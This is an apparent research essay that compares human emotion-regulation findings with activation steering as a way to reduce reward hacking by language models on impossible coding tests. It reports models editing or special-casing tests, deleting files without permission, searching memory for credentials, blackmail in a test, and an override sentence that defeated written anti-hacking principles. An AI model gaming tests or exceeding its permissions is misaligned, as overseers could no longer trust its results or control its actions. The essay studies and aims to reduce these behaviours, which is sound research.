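A strategy's overall score therefore depends on the mix of measures. Suppose an experiment takes one measure of each kind, and count "no reliable effect" as zero. Cognitive change would average (0.45 + 0 + 0.55) / 3 = 0.33, fairly close to response modulation's average of (0 − 0.19 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.24. Without the behavioral measure, the averages would be about 0.23 and −0.10, respectively. Suppression does well on the behavioral measure, which scores people on what they were told to hide.

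The same problem would arise with a language model. If a developer asked a model to sound calm and then judged its state by its wording, the instruction would almost certainly appear to work.

### Feelings and the body

Gross showed people a film of an amputation, and coders who didn't know which instructions each person had received rated how much disgust they showed. The rating rose by 2.30 points in people who just watched, 0.82 in those who reappraised and 0.35 in those who suppressed, so suppression reduced visible disgust the most. But only the reappraisal group reported feeling less disgust than the people who just watched.

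Suppression also came with more activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action. Skin conductance, a measure of sweating, rose by 0.79 units in the suppression group and 0.34 in people who just watched the film. Blood vessels in the fingers also narrowed more. Reappraisal didn't produce these increases. Gross had predicted that it would calm the body, but it didn't, and he suggested that the film may have been too powerful.

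The reappraisal group may have reported less disgust because Gross had asked them to feel less. In his 2002 review, he addresses this possibility by citing an experiment that measured the startle response to a sudden noise, which is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer. That experiment also found that reappraisal reduced emotional responding.

In a 1997 study, Gross and Robert Levenson found that suppressing sadness or amusement increased sympathetic activity. Suppression had no such effect during a neutral film, when people had only yawns and lip-biting to hold back. This suggests that the increase comes from holding back an emotional impulse and not just from keeping still. Hiding amusement also made people feel less amused, but hiding disgust or sadness didn't noticeably change how disgusted or sad they felt.

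Suppression's effect on the body looks less certain across the wider literature. Zaehringer and colleagues found 78 studies of people trying to reduce negative emotions, and pooled 68 of them, with 4,474 participants. They analyzed each bodily measure separately, because a strategy might affect sweating without affecting heart rate. Across 31 samples, suppression raised skin conductance by an average of 0.11, which chance could explain. Gross's 1998 experiment had found 0.41. About 78% of the variation between those samples reflected real differences between studies, so the average is a poor guide to what a new study would find.

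Of the 11 bodily measures that Zaehringer and colleagues analyzed for suppression, three showed a statistically significant change. Finger temperature fell (d = −0.33), which fits with strain, because narrowed blood vessels make fingers colder. Breathing became shallower (d = −0.29). But average blood pressure also fell (d = −0.34), although strain should raise it. The blood pressure result came from only six samples, three of them from the same project. Reappraisal had little effect on most measures, but it slowed the heart very slightly (d = −0.09) and reduced activity in the muscle that furrows the brow (d = −0.32).

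Newer experiments also challenge the claim that suppression leaves negative feelings intact. In *Conceal and Don't Feel as Much?* (2024), Jessica Jones and colleagues had each person try different strategies and compared the results within each person. Suppressing expression reduced negative feelings more than responding naturally did, and more than people's general attempts to reduce their negative emotions. In a more recent experiment, *The influence of emotion regulation on convergent thinking under different cognitive loads*, people who suppressed felt better than those who viewed the material freely but worse than those who reappraised.

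By contrast, Brady and colleagues pooled 11 studies that compared age groups and found that suppressing expression barely changed feelings in young adults (0.04) or older ones (0.10). The disagreement may be partly due to method, because comparing people with themselves removes the large differences between individuals and makes small effects easier to detect. The evidence now supports a weaker claim than Gross's original one: suppression can reduce negative feelings, but less reliably than reappraisal does.

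### Memory, mistakes and other people

Keeping a straight face takes attention, and Gross argued that this leaves less for everything else. He and Jane Richards tested this by showing people a film in which a couple fight over the husband's affair. People who had suppressed their expressions did worse on a surprise test of details from the film and were less confident in their answers.

A second experiment used slides and added a reappraisal group, who viewed them with the detached interest of a medical professional. Suppression impaired memory for the spoken information that accompanied each slide, but reappraisal did not. The impairment was just as large for mildly emotional slides as for strongly emotional ones, so it seems to come from the act of suppressing rather than the amount of emotion held back. Suppression didn't reliably affect memory for the pictures themselves. Gross's explanation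 is that people kept silently telling themselves things like "I need to keep my face still", which competed with the words they were supposed to remember.

Richards and Gross also studied how often 76 people habitually used suppression and reappraisal. Those who more often used suppression remembered fewer of the emotional episodes they had recorded in a diary, with correlations of −0.27 and −0.33 on two measures of suppression. The correlation for reappraisal was 0.05.

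The effect of suppression most relevant to a coding agent may be a reduced ability to notice mistakes. In *Suppression (but Not Reappraisal) Impairs Subsequent Error Detection*, Wang, Yang and Wang (2014) showed students a nine-minute film clip in which a boy watches his father die after a boxing match. The students then did what they believed was an unrelated task. They had to identify the color in which color words were printed, which is hard when the word "red" appears in green. On these mismatched trials, the suppression group made errors 12.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% for students who had just watched the clip and 8.4% for those who had reappraised. Over 180 mismatched trials, the suppression group made six or seven more errors per person than those who had just watched.

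Wang and colleagues also recorded a brain signal that appears within a fraction of a second after an error. It was much weaker in the suppression group (−1.9 microvolts) than in students who had only watched (−6.3 microvolts). Suppression may therefore have made the students' errors harder for them to detect, as well as more frequent.

This is weak evidence on its own. The analysis covered 47 people in three groups, and the difference in errors between suppression and just watching only narrowly reached statistical significance. Participants were told to suppress both their feelings and their expressions, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. It also drew on the theory that self-control uses up a limited resource, which large replication attempts have since called into question. More broadly, *Rethinking the link between cognitive control and emotion regulation* (Schulze, Mueller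 and colleagues) describes the behavioral evidence connecting emotion regulation to abilities such as inhibition as inconsistent.

Suppression can also affect the other person in a conversation. In *The social consequences of expressive suppression* (2003), Emily Butler and colleagues had pairs of women who were strangers discuss an upsetting topic. They secretly told one woman in some pairs to suppress her emotions, and one woman in other pairs to reappraise. Only suppression disrupted the conversation and raised the partner's blood pressure. The suppressors' own blood pressure barely differed from that of women who behaved naturally (d = −0.09), according to figures compiled by Zaehringer and colleagues.

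Gross also points out that hiding emotions deprives other people of useful information. If someone hides their anger, the person who offended them may carry on instead of apologizing. Similarly, if a model stops writing "I'm stuck", its developers could miss a clue that a test is broken.

### How far the costs depend on culture

Most of the experiments so far took place in the United States or Europe. If suppression were harmful in itself, people who suppress often should do badly everywhere. *Suppression Benefits Boys in Taiwan* (Yeh, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reports a meta-analysis by Hu and colleagues in which the correlation between suppression and signs of poor mental health was 0.19 in Western samples and 0.06 in Eastern ones. The variation that the two measures share (the square of the correlation) is therefore less than 4% even in the Western samples, and well under 1% in the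 Eastern ones.

One explanation is that hiding an emotion means different things in different cultures. Where people value harmony, holding back anger can be a way of looking after a relationship. *Emotion regulation and culture* (2007) tested this among Americans. People with Western European values who suppressed their emotions during a conversation became less responsive and more hostile, and left a worse impression on their partners. These effects were weaker in people who held more Asian values.

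A simple division between East and West doesn't hold up well, though. The largest recent meta-analysis, *Emotion regulation and mental health across cultures* (2025), covered 249 articles and about 150,000 people in 37 countries or regions, and used measures of national culture instead of two blocs. Habitual suppression had a worse association with mental health in younger samples and in cultures that were more competitive or more permissive about gratifying desires. Reappraisal had a better association in cultures that were more competitive, more tolerant of uncertainty and more focused on the short term. *Emotion Regulation Flexibility and Tendency Differentially Predict Mental Health Across Cultures* surveyed about 500 people in China and Germany repeatedly during their daily lives and found that those who tended to suppress had more symptoms in both countries.

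These findings are mostly correlations between habits and well-being, so poor mental health could lead to suppression as easily as the reverse. They still matter for predictions about models. Some of suppression's harms seem to depend on social expectations, and there is no reason to assume a model would inherit those harms.

### When reappraisal fails or does harm

Reappraisal takes time and thought. *Which emotion regulation strategy is efficient for whom?* notes that people are less likely to attempt it when an emotion is strong, because it is then hard to reinterpret the situation. Choosing a different situation may be better in those cases. Reappraisal can still work at high intensity. It reduced disgust during the amputation film, and nobody in the reappraisal group asked to stop the film, whereas seven people in the other two groups did. But those students received their instructions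 in advance and had already watched a film about burns, so their task was easier than coming up with a new interpretation while panicking.

A second limit is that the new interpretation may be false. In a 1960s experiment that Gross describes, Richard Lazarus showed students a film of a circumcision ritual. For some, he added a soundtrack that denied the pain and emphasized the joyful side of the procedure. These students sweated less and reported better moods than students who saw the film in silence, although later attempts to replicate this had mixed results. The soundtrack seems to have worked by misdescribing what was on the screen. Gross warned that unrealistic reappraisal could make people feel better but leave them in danger, because they could overlook hazards at work or a partner's abuse.

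Reappraisal is a poor substitute for action when a problem can be fixed. *A Person-by-Situation Approach to Emotion Regulation* (Troy, Shallcross and Mauss, 2013) measured people's ability to reappraise and the recent stress in their lives. People who were better at reappraisal were less depressed if their stress was beyond their control, but more depressed if it was controllable. The study was correlational, but a plausible explanation is that someone who can feel fine about a fixable problem has less reason to fix it.

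The thought "this exam is too long for everybody" helps the student if the exam really is too long and they can do nothing about it, but harms them if they have misread the instructions and need to answer only half the questions.

Reappraisal can also help people do wrong, so making someone less emotional doesn't necessarily make them behave better. Gross observes that the strategies that let medical professionals do their work may also reduce a torturer's distress at a victim's suffering.

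### Anxiety and cheating

The meta-analyses above cover outcomes such as feelings, facial expressions, bodily responses and mental health, but not cheating. The experiments on memory and errors come closer to measuring performance, but a person can remember badly or make mistakes without being dishonest.

There is separate evidence that anxiety can cause cheating. *Anxious, Threatened, and Also Unethical* (Kouchaki and Desai, 2015) found that people in an anxious state cheated more to make money than people in a neutral state. Anxiety made people feel threatened, which appeared to make them more willing to put their own interests first. The result resembles the steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which an induced "desperate" state increased reward hacking.

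We can't safely conclude that reappraisal reduces cheating. Even if it does so by reducing anxiety, the effect may be small. Suppose each standard deviation of anxiety adds 10 percentage points to the rate of cheating, a number chosen only for illustration. If reappraisal reduced anxiety by 0.45 standard deviations, the average effect of cognitive change on reported feelings, it would lower the rate by 4.5 points. It would not change the behavior of people who cheat calmly because they benefit from it.

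Reappraisal could also increase cheating if it reduces unpleasant emotions that discourage it, such as fear of getting caught or guilt toward others. Something similar may have happened in the blackmail test, where steering Sonnet 4.5 away from "nervous" made blackmail more common. A strategy's effect depends on whether the emotion it reduces was encouraging the misconduct or discouraging it.

### Predictions for language models

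The human evidence supports four predictions about models. They are rough because they substitute a vector's activity for a feeling and wording for emotional expression, but each is falsifiable and so worth testing.

Response modulation has an effect of 0.90 on visible behavior but no reliable effect on feelings. This supports the expectation that asking a model to sound calm will mostly change its wording, and not its "desperate" activity or reward hacking. Jones and colleagues' results are compatible with some real calming, but if the instruction reduced hacking as much as reappraisal does, the prediction would be wrong. The model might also miss more errors, depending on how it follows the instruction. If it keeps reminding itself in its visible reasoning to stay composed, it might lose track of the specification, much as people lost track of spoken details. If it just leaves out emotional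 words, it might not miss any more errors than usual.

In people, reappraising the situation had an average effect of 0.36, compared with 0.23 for reappraising the reaction and −0.04 for suppressing the feeling. Changing how a model interprets a failed test should therefore reduce hacking more than telling it to change its reaction. For example, "A failed test may mean the test is wrong" should work better than "don't feel desperate". Such an instruction should also work better before the failures begin than after dozens of them, although the human evidence on this is thinner. These differences are small, so testing them takes many runs. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in cheating from 86% to 77% would require nearly 300 runs in each condition.

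Telling a model not to think about cheating should do little good and may backfire. Suppressing thoughts had a slightly negative average effect in people, and the white bear experiment suggests this is because trying not to think of something brings it to mind. With a model, merely mentioning cheating may suggest it, as seems to have happened with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Reappraisal should help most when the model can't solve the task, and could do harm when it can. A calmer reading of failure removes pointless pressure if a test is wrong, but if the model's own code is wrong, it might lead the model to blame the test and stop looking for the bug. An experiment that used only impossible tasks would miss this harm, so researchers should include solvable tasks and count correct solutions and false complaints about the tests as well as hacks.

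## Whether steering is suppression, reappraisal or neither

Steering doesn't fit Gross's definition of suppression, which covers only the outward signs of an emotion. Subtracting "desperate", adding "calm" or capping "desperate" changes the model's internal state and may leave its wording unchanged. Steering would resemble reappraisal if it led the model to interpret its failed tests differently, but no published experiment on reward hacking appears to have measured this. For now, the closest human comparison is a sedative, which changes how people feel without giving them a new way to think about their problem.

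If steering works like reappraisal, a steered model should also behave better in untested situations. If it works like a sedative, the benefit should end when the steering does, and the model might reason less carefully while it is being steered.

### Five criteria

An intervention can change the expression of an emotion, the state behind it, or the interpretation that produced it. Placing steering at the response stage doesn't settle whether it changes expression or state, because that stage covers both. The textbook *Chapter 14* divides response modulation into strategies that change feelings or arousal, such as deep breathing and alcohol, and strategies that change behavior, such as keeping a straight face.

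Timing is a weaker guide to whether steering is suppression or reappraisal. If a student takes a heart-slowing drug an hour before an exam, the drug acts on their reaction, not on what the exam means to them, even though they took it early. Similarly, adding "calm" from the first token is early, but that doesn't show that it changes how the model interprets the task.

Steering also differs from suppression in who does the regulating. In the suppression experiments, participants had to carry out the researchers' instruction themselves, and that effort seems to have impaired their memory. A steered model has no instruction to keep in mind, so there is less reason to expect the same impairment.

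Models can also regulate themselves if they have the tools. *Machinic Psychopharmacology* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gave two Qwen models 40 steering vectors that they could apply to themselves. In about 1,000 runs on ordinary math problems, neither model used one. When a simulated user rejected every answer for five rounds, the smaller model steered itself in up to 68% of runs, depending on the user's tone. The vector it used second most often was called "dumbed_down". *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) gave another model a tool that removed steering. The model removed strongly negative steering on about 35% of turns, compared with about 7% for steering in random directions. This kind of self-regulation is more like taking or refusing a pill than reconsidering a problem.

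Unlike suppression, reappraisal changes how a person interprets a situation. Gross's example is a student who thinks "it's only a test" instead of treating the exam as a measure of their worth. Goldenberg and Gross say the judgments involved include whether a situation matters to the person, whether they can control it, and who caused it. For a coding agent, the equivalents would be how much passing matters, whether there is an honest way to finish, and whether the fault lies in its own code or in the test.

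The last criterion is whether the effect outlasts the intervention. A person can keep a straight face only as long as they make the effort, and a sedative wears off. A new interpretation can change how the person feels for as long as they believe it.

### The four interventions compared

The table applies these criteria to three kinds of steering and to a written reason, such as "One of the tests may be wrong, and reporting that is a good result".

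| Criterion | Subtracting "desperate" | Adding "calm" | Capping "desperate" | Giving a reason why failing is acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What changes | The state. The edit lowers the projection directly, and the wording may stay the same. | The state, and probably its expression, since removing "calm" produced outbursts. | The state, but only at its peaks. | The interpretation, if the model accepts the reason. The state may follow. |
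| When it changes | From the start, including before any failure. | From the start, including before any failure. | During the reaction, once the projection passes the threshold. | Before the failures, if the reason is in the prompt. |
| Who changes it | The developer. The model need not know. | The developer. The model need not know. | The developer sets the threshold, and the model's own activity triggers the edit. | The developer supplies the reason, but the model has to apply it. |
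| Whether the reading of the task changes | Unknown. If the vector partly represents having no way out, subtracting it could change the reading. | Unknown. Failure might seem less serious, or the model might just react less. | Unknown. The cap leaves any reading formed below the threshold alone. | This is the aim, but a model can repeat a reason without relying on it. |
| Whether the effect lasts | Possibly, through the text and stored computations that steering has shaped. | Possibly, for the same reason. Calm wording would also stay in view. | Probably less, because fewer tokens carry the edit. | While the reason stays in the context and nothing overrides it. |
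| Closest human comparison | A drug that blunts one kind of distress | A sedative or relaxation | A sedative taken only during a panic | Reappraisal |

Subtracting "desperate" and adding "calm" are different interventions, even if both reduce hacking. The two vectors aren't exact opposites, so each edit changes things that the other doesn't. "Calm" also seems more closely tied to tone, since subtracting it made the model's distress visible, while adding "desperate" sometimes didn't. A developer who adds "calm" and sees more relaxed writing therefore can't tell how much the edit changed beyond tone.

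Anthropic's post suggests two remedies that belong in different columns of the table. Teaching models not to associate failed tests with desperation would change what failure means to them. Strengthening representations of calm would change their state, but not necessarily what failure means to them.

### Steering as a sedative

Gross's scheme places drugs at the response stage, including those that slow the heart and those that reduce anxiety. An anxiety drug changes the state as well as its expression, so it is quite unlike keeping a straight face. Steering resembles such a drug. Both work without giving the person or model a reason or needing their agreement, and their effects generally depend on the dose.

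The best evidence for the comparison comes from Anthropic's work on an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers found coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. They cut each transcript just before the destructive step and had the model continue from there. Steering with vectors for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effects. The model was generally less likely to go ahead when it deliberated, apparently because deliberating drew its attention to the risks.

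The same pattern appeared without steering. Positive emotion vectors were more active, and negative ones less active, just before destructive actions than at similar moments when the model paused to think. Anthropic tentatively suggests that positive emotion vectors push the model to act immediately, while negative ones push it to stop and think. The model's behavior is comparable to that of a sedated person who skips a safety check.

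Sedation could also reduce reward hacking by making the model think too little to work out exploits. It would then also find fewer honest solutions to hard problems. If "calm" steering worked this way, tests on impossible tasks would show less reward hacking but not the loss of ability, which would appear only on solvable tasks.

There is also a good argument against the comparison. A drug can slow a racing heart without changing the thought "I'm going to fail" because the heart and the thought are separate. A language model has no body, and it represents both the emotion and the task as patterns in the same activations, so an edit aimed at one may well change the other.

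The vectors' effects are also more specific than those of a general sedative. In the Mythos Preview experiments, steering toward "cautious" or "analytical" increased deliberation, as did steering toward frustration. Caution needn't involve distress, so deliberation doesn't simply rise and fall with how agitated the model is. If "calm" steering left deliberation and problem-solving intact, it would be more like relaxation than sedation, since people can relax and still think clearly.

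In people, an intervention on the body may also change how they interpret a situation. Alcohol relaxes the muscles, but psychologists have also argued that it narrows attention to whatever is most immediate, which can make a distant worry disappear. A steering vector could likewise act at more than one stage.

### How steering might change the model's interpretation

The best case for calling steering a form of reappraisal starts with where the edit happens. In people, appraisal comes before the response. Researchers usually steer a model at a middle layer, before the model has chosen its next word. Meek and colleagues, for example, steered at layer 35 of a 64-layer model, which left more than 20 layers to process the altered activation. The edit might therefore affect how the model interprets a failed test. The model also reads its own output, so a change in one sentence can affect how it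 interprets the next failure.

Some experiments support part of this argument. In *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025), steering changed which emotion a model detected in a text while largely preserving the text's meaning. For most emotions, the model gave the intended label more than 80% of the time. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering changed a model's beliefs about a story as it unfolded. Steering toward "sadness" also affected the model's belief about anger.

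*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers a theory of how this could work. It treats a model as weighing possible concepts by Bayes' rule. Text in the context supplies evidence, while steering changes how likely each concept seemed before the evidence arrived. Applied to a coding agent, the concept might be "cheating is the only way through". If every failure is equally strong evidence for it, then after n failures:

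odds = starting odds × Lⁿ

Here L is the factor by which each failure multiplies the odds. If the starting odds are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and each failure doubles them, they reach 4 to 1, or 80%, after four failures. If steering divides the starting odds by eight, they begin at 1 to 32 and reach only 1 to 2, or 33%, after four failures. They reach 4 to 1 after seven, so steering has delayed the belief by three failures.

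A good reason could instead lower L. If the model expects some tests to be wrong, a failed test is much weaker evidence that it has to cheat. With L at 1.1 and the original starting odds, the probability after seven failures is still only about 33%. These numbers are invented, and the theory concerns how models learn from examples in a prompt, so applying it to repeated failure is a guess. Still, it predicts a testable difference between the two interventions. A fixed amount of steering should lose its advantage as failures accumulate, while a reason that the model accepts should keep more of its effect.

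*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) shows mathematically that steering can imitate part of what a prompt does. A model gathers information from earlier tokens through attention heads, each of which outputs a weighted average of values from those tokens. Suppose an existing token has weight 2 and value 1, and a new instruction adds a token with weight 1 and value 4. Together they contribute a weight of 3 and a weighted total of 2 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 6. Steering could produce the same contribution by changing the existing token's weight to 3 and its value to 2.

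Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, a steering vector can match an instruction's effect on a single attention head while the rest of the context stays fixed. The match gets worse as the model's state moves away from the one used to construct the vector, and generally also as the prompt gets longer. An activation edit can therefore reproduce some of an instruction's effect, but the proof doesn't show that steering toward "calm" has the same effect as telling the model that one of the tests may be wrong.

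### What remains when steering stops

Berg and Kaiser tested directly whether an evaluation formed during steering persists after the steering stops. A model wrote about two imaginary zones with meaningless names, visiting each six times. The researchers steered it toward a positive or negative state only during its visits to one zone, then turned the steering off and asked it to choose which zone to continue in. The model tended to choose the steered zone after positive steering and avoid it after negative steering.

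Part of the effect came from the text, because a negatively steered model wrote gloomier descriptions and later read them. To test for other causes, Berg and Kaiser had models write every description without steering and steered them only while they processed the finished text. Models store intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and only these stored results now differed. These differences still changed the choice in five of the seven models.

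This looks more like an evaluation of the zone as good or bad for anyone than a passing mood. When the descriptions were about visits by a person called Maya, steering changed the model's own choice by about the same amount. It also changed the model's prediction of what someone who had never visited either zone would choose.

However, most of the models could still accurately repeat what they had written about a zone, so their memory of the facts seemed intact. Steering may therefore change how bad something seems without changing what the model knows about it. A steered coding agent might still recognize that a test contradicts the specification but treat the failure as less serious.

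Whether steering with a "calm" vector counts as reappraisal depends on how strictly the term is defined. A milder evaluation of failure comes close to Gross's definition. But a student who thinks "this exam is too long for everybody" also gains a reason for that evaluation, and the reason supports other conclusions, such as that it's worth telling the teacher. A "calm" vector doesn't supply such a reason, and at most might make the model more likely to come up with one.

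Zhu and Zhu also found effects that outlasted steering. They compared steering throughout a response with steering only a few tokens, starting at the end of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, steering even a single token often produced much of the effect of steering throughout. On math problems, it could influence the format of an answer that came only after a stretch of reasoning. They leave open whether the effect lasts because of a belief-like state inside the model or because of the text the model has already written.

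These results fit the sedative comparison less well, because a sedative wears off. But the tasks were simple, and nothing in them kept pushing the model back toward its old behavior, as each new failure would in a coding task.

### Four interventions with the same hacking rate

Suppose a model hacks on 40 out of 100 impossible tasks, and each of the four interventions reduces this to 10. With three of them, the model now treats an honest failure as acceptable. With the cap, its answers and choices still consistently treat passing as required. This is plausible because a cap limits the reaction to failure without giving the model any reason to treat passing as less important. A developer who looked only at the hacking rate would see no difference between the four.

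If we remove each intervention halfway through a long task, the capped model's next failures can push "desperate" activity as high as before, and its hacking should rise back toward 40%. In the other three cases, hacking could stay low for a while if the model has already written something like "report the faulty test to the user", because it will keep reading that plan. In a new conversation, hacking would return to 40% in all four cases, since none of the interventions changes the model's parameters.

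The cap would never act if the task also had a loophole that was easy to find, such as an answer file left in the working folder. The capped model would find the file on its first attempt, before any failure had raised "desperate" activity. It would still treat passing as necessary, so it would copy the answers. A model that treated honest failure as acceptable would have less reason to copy them, although it might do so anyway because copying is easy.

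Meek and colleagues reduced hacking from 27% to 2% with written principles against it, or to 3% by capping activation along a direction associated with hacking. The written principles lost most of their benefit when the user's message included a sentence saying that the only goal was to pass the tests and that any rule preventing this didn't apply. They didn't test the capped model with this sentence.

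Their result complicates the thought experiment because it shows that another instruction can override a written reason. No instruction can switch off a cap, but one could still lead a capped model to an exploit that barely activates the capped direction. The two methods can therefore produce equal hacking rates and still have different weaknesses. Which weakness matters more depends on whether a developer expects hostile instructions or new loopholes.

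Anthropic also found a case in which opposite edits reduced the same misbehavior. In one transcript, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials that it wasn't supposed to have. When researchers reduced a feature associated with unsafe and risky code, the model didn't consider searching the memory and worked on the task by ordinary means. When they increased the feature moderately, the model often described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. A count of credential searches would have scored both edits as improvements, even though the increase often stopped work on the task.

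Meek and colleagues' hacking direction has a similar problem. Steering away from hacking also pushed the model toward finishing its turn, because the examples of declining to hack usually came just before the model submitted its work. Some of the fall in hacking could therefore come from the model stopping earlier rather than from a weaker drive to pass.

### Measurements that would settle the question

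Suppression, reappraisal and sedation lead to different predictions, so a few extra measurements could distinguish between them. The table applies when the intervention has already reduced hacking on familiar tasks.

| Measurement | Suppression | Reappraisal | Sedation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's account of the task after several failures | Same account in calmer words | Failure is acceptable, or the test may be wrong | Same account, perhaps with less detail |
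| Hacking after the intervention stops | Returns quickly | Stays lower while the new reading lasts | Returns as the effect fades |
| Use of a loophole that needs no struggle | Little change | Falls | Little change, or a rise if the model checks less |
| Deliberation and success on solvable tasks | Possibly more missed errors | Little change | Both fall |

The most direct test of reappraisal is to ask the model about the task. Researchers could pause a run after the third failure and ask whether an honest solution exists, whether the code or the test is at fault, and how bad it would be to report failure. They should turn steering off before asking, since a steered model might give calmer answers even if its view of the task hadn't changed. They could then have the model reprocess the same text without steering, as Berg and Kaiser did, and ask again. Any difference between the two sets of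 answers would come from what steering left in the stored computations.

A model's self-reports need careful controls, though. UK AISI asked models to pick out which of ten vectors had just affected them. The larger model gave the right answer a probability about 14 percentage points higher when it could use traces of the steering than when the researchers had cleared them. Without those traces, the probability was near the 10% expected by chance. The models also acted intoxicated when they had received no steering and only thought they had taken a "drug". Asking about the task instead of the model's feelings should reduce this problem, and researchers shouldn't tell the model that it has been steered.

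A second test would use the model's activations instead of its self-reports. Researchers could train a simple classifier on activations from prompts without emotional language to distinguish tasks that have an honest solution from tasks that don't. They could then check whether steering with "calm" changes the classifier's output on an impossible task. If hacking fell but the output stayed the same, the model probably still represented the task as impossible. It might care less about failing, though, so researchers would still need to ask the questions about how much passing matters.

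Researchers have made some of these measurements, but in other settings. Meek and colleagues found that their cap changed performance on solvable tasks little, but it was applied to a hacking direction rather than to "desperate". Berg and Kaiser measured what remained after steering, but for choices between imaginary places. No published results appear to cover how steering with "desperate" or "calm" on coding tasks affects the model's account of the task, hacking after steering stops midway, or the use of loopholes that need no struggle. A study could measure all three with the impossible tasks that Anthropic and others already use, provided it also included solvable ones to detect sedation.

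## Changing the task before pressure builds

Psychologists have studied early changes to a situation mostly as a way to resist temptation. In *Situational Strategies for Self-Control* (2016), Angela Duckworth, Tamar Gendler and James Gross extend the process model from emotions to impulses. They argue that self-control takes less effort when people choose or change a situation in advance. For example, a dieter can ask the waiter not to bring the dessert cart, and a student can leave their phone at home when going to the library.

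*Self‐control strategies to reduce meat consumption* notes that the evidence that acting early works better is mixed. Baldwin, Haimovitz and colleagues (2022), in *Self-control and SAT outcomes*, surveyed 5,563 high school students about how they made themselves practice for the SAT, a US college entrance exam. The survey listed twelve strategies, such as studying somewhere free of distractions or disabling one's phone, and one item for willpower, "I just forced myself to do it". After adjusting for earlier test scores and family background, using at least one strategy predicted a score 19 points higher, compared with 7 points for willpower. The average score was 1,248, so both differences are small. Students who used strategies also practiced more, which seemed to explain their higher scores. A second survey of 14,259 students found the same pattern.

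These results don't isolate the effect of changing the situation, because the twelve strategies included ways of thinking, such as remembering that frustration is a sign of learning, and 64% of students used both willpower and a strategy. The students also chose their own methods, so the more organized ones may have chosen different methods. In a week-long study that Baldwin and colleagues cite, willpower worked as well as the other strategies. An older experiment supports changing the situation more directly. Preschoolers waited longer for a treat when an overturned tray hid it from view.

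Hiding a treat removes a temptation, but a coding agent with an impossible task is also under pressure to meet a goal, so research on goals is closer to its situation. In a 2004 experiment, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma found that people who missed a set goal were more likely to behave unethically than people who were simply trying to do their best. The effect was particularly strong among those who fell just short, as an agent does when it passes every test except a faulty one.

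Another difference is who makes the change. Association for Psychological Science's *Researchers Propose a New Framework for Understanding Self-Control* distinguishes strategies that people use on themselves from those that others set up for them, such as speed cameras or automatic enrollment in a savings plan. A developer who changes a model's task sets up the second kind, and the benefit may disappear when the model works in another setting.

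### Pressure and opportunity

Here, *pressure* means anything that makes honest work fail or gives failure bad consequences, and *opportunity* means access to an exploit. A developer can reduce pressure by giving the model tasks it can solve, tools that work, enough time and tokens, and a permitted way to report that a task is impossible. The developer can reduce opportunity by making the test file read-only, or by cutting off internet access when the answers are online.

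Reducing pressure and blocking the shortcut can each lower the number of hacks, but only reducing pressure should also lower "desperate" activity. In the summing task that Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a realistic time limit would have let the model's first, honest solution pass. If Anthropic had kept the impossible limit and blocked the shortcut, the model would have kept failing, and its "desperate" activity might have stayed high, as it did in the model whose tool failed 847 times.

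Reducing the opportunity to hack works regardless of why the model does it. If training has taught a model to pursue a high score whether or not it is struggling, reducing pressure may do little, but blocking the exploit still works.

### How often models cheat on impossible tasks

Much of the evidence on these changes comes from ImpossibleBench. Zhong and colleagues built it from two sets of ordinary problems: 103 hard algorithm puzzles from LiveCodeBench, and 349 real software bugs from SWE-bench, where a fix can involve several files. They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in one of two ways:

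- A *one-off* change replaces a single expected answer, as in the faulty `is_prime(7)` test.
- A *conflicting* change keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it, so `is_prime(7)` would have to be both true and false.

For the SWE-bench tasks, they then ran the known correct fix against the altered tests and discarded any task where the fix still passed. Developers can use the same check in reverse. If a known correct solution fails the tests, the task needs repair before a model sees it.

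Ordinary benchmarks contain such defects too. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude models both altered and unaltered LiveCodeBench problems. At least one of the unaltered problems had a test that contradicted the problem's instructions, and in three runs the agent changed its code to fit that test.

The table gives cheating rates on impossible tasks. The studies used different tasks and instructions, so readers can't use the table to rank models from different rows.

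| Source | Tasks | Cheating rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhong and colleagues | SWE-bench, one-off | GPT-5 76% |
| Zhong and colleagues | SWE-bench, conflicting | GPT-5 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50%, o3 49% |
| Zhong and colleagues | LiveCodeBench, one-off | GPT-5 2.9% |
| Ghosh | LiveCodeBench, one-off | Claude Sonnet 5.5 43%, Claude Opus 5.5 6%, Claude Haiku 5.5 3% |
| Ghosh | LiveCodeBench, conflicting | 0% for all three |
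| Ozer and Nti | 20 short Python tasks, one-off | Gemini 3.6 Flash 100%, GPT-5.6 Sol 86%, Kimi K3 69%, Qwen3.7-Plus 69%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 65%, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 0% |

*CheatBench* (2026) found that current models still cheat often across ten categories of task, including some outside coding, such as mathematical research and professional knowledge work.

Ghosh's results for Sonnet 5.5 show how much opportunity can affect cheating. The model cheated on 39 of 90 one-off tasks and none of the 90 conflicting ones, although both kinds were impossible. Its only method was to write a special case for the faulty test, and a single special case can't return the two different answers that a conflicting task requires for the same input. The benchmark counts only successful cheating, so the zero doesn't show that the model was any less inclined to cheat.

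The effect of difficulty depends on whether the task can be solved. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible tasks adapted from easy ones, perhaps because a model has to understand a program before it can exploit it. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models on twenty tasks and found that more models tended to attempt hacks on the harder ones, perhaps because honest work was more likely to fail. If so, matching tasks to what a model can do should reduce hacking, but only when the tasks have honest solutions.

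### Closing off exploits

Hiding the tests from models brought cheating on the SWE-bench tasks close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable problems. Zhong and colleagues found that making the tests read-only was a reasonable compromise. It restored performance on the original problems and worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests. It didn't stop models from writing special cases or redefining the equality operator.

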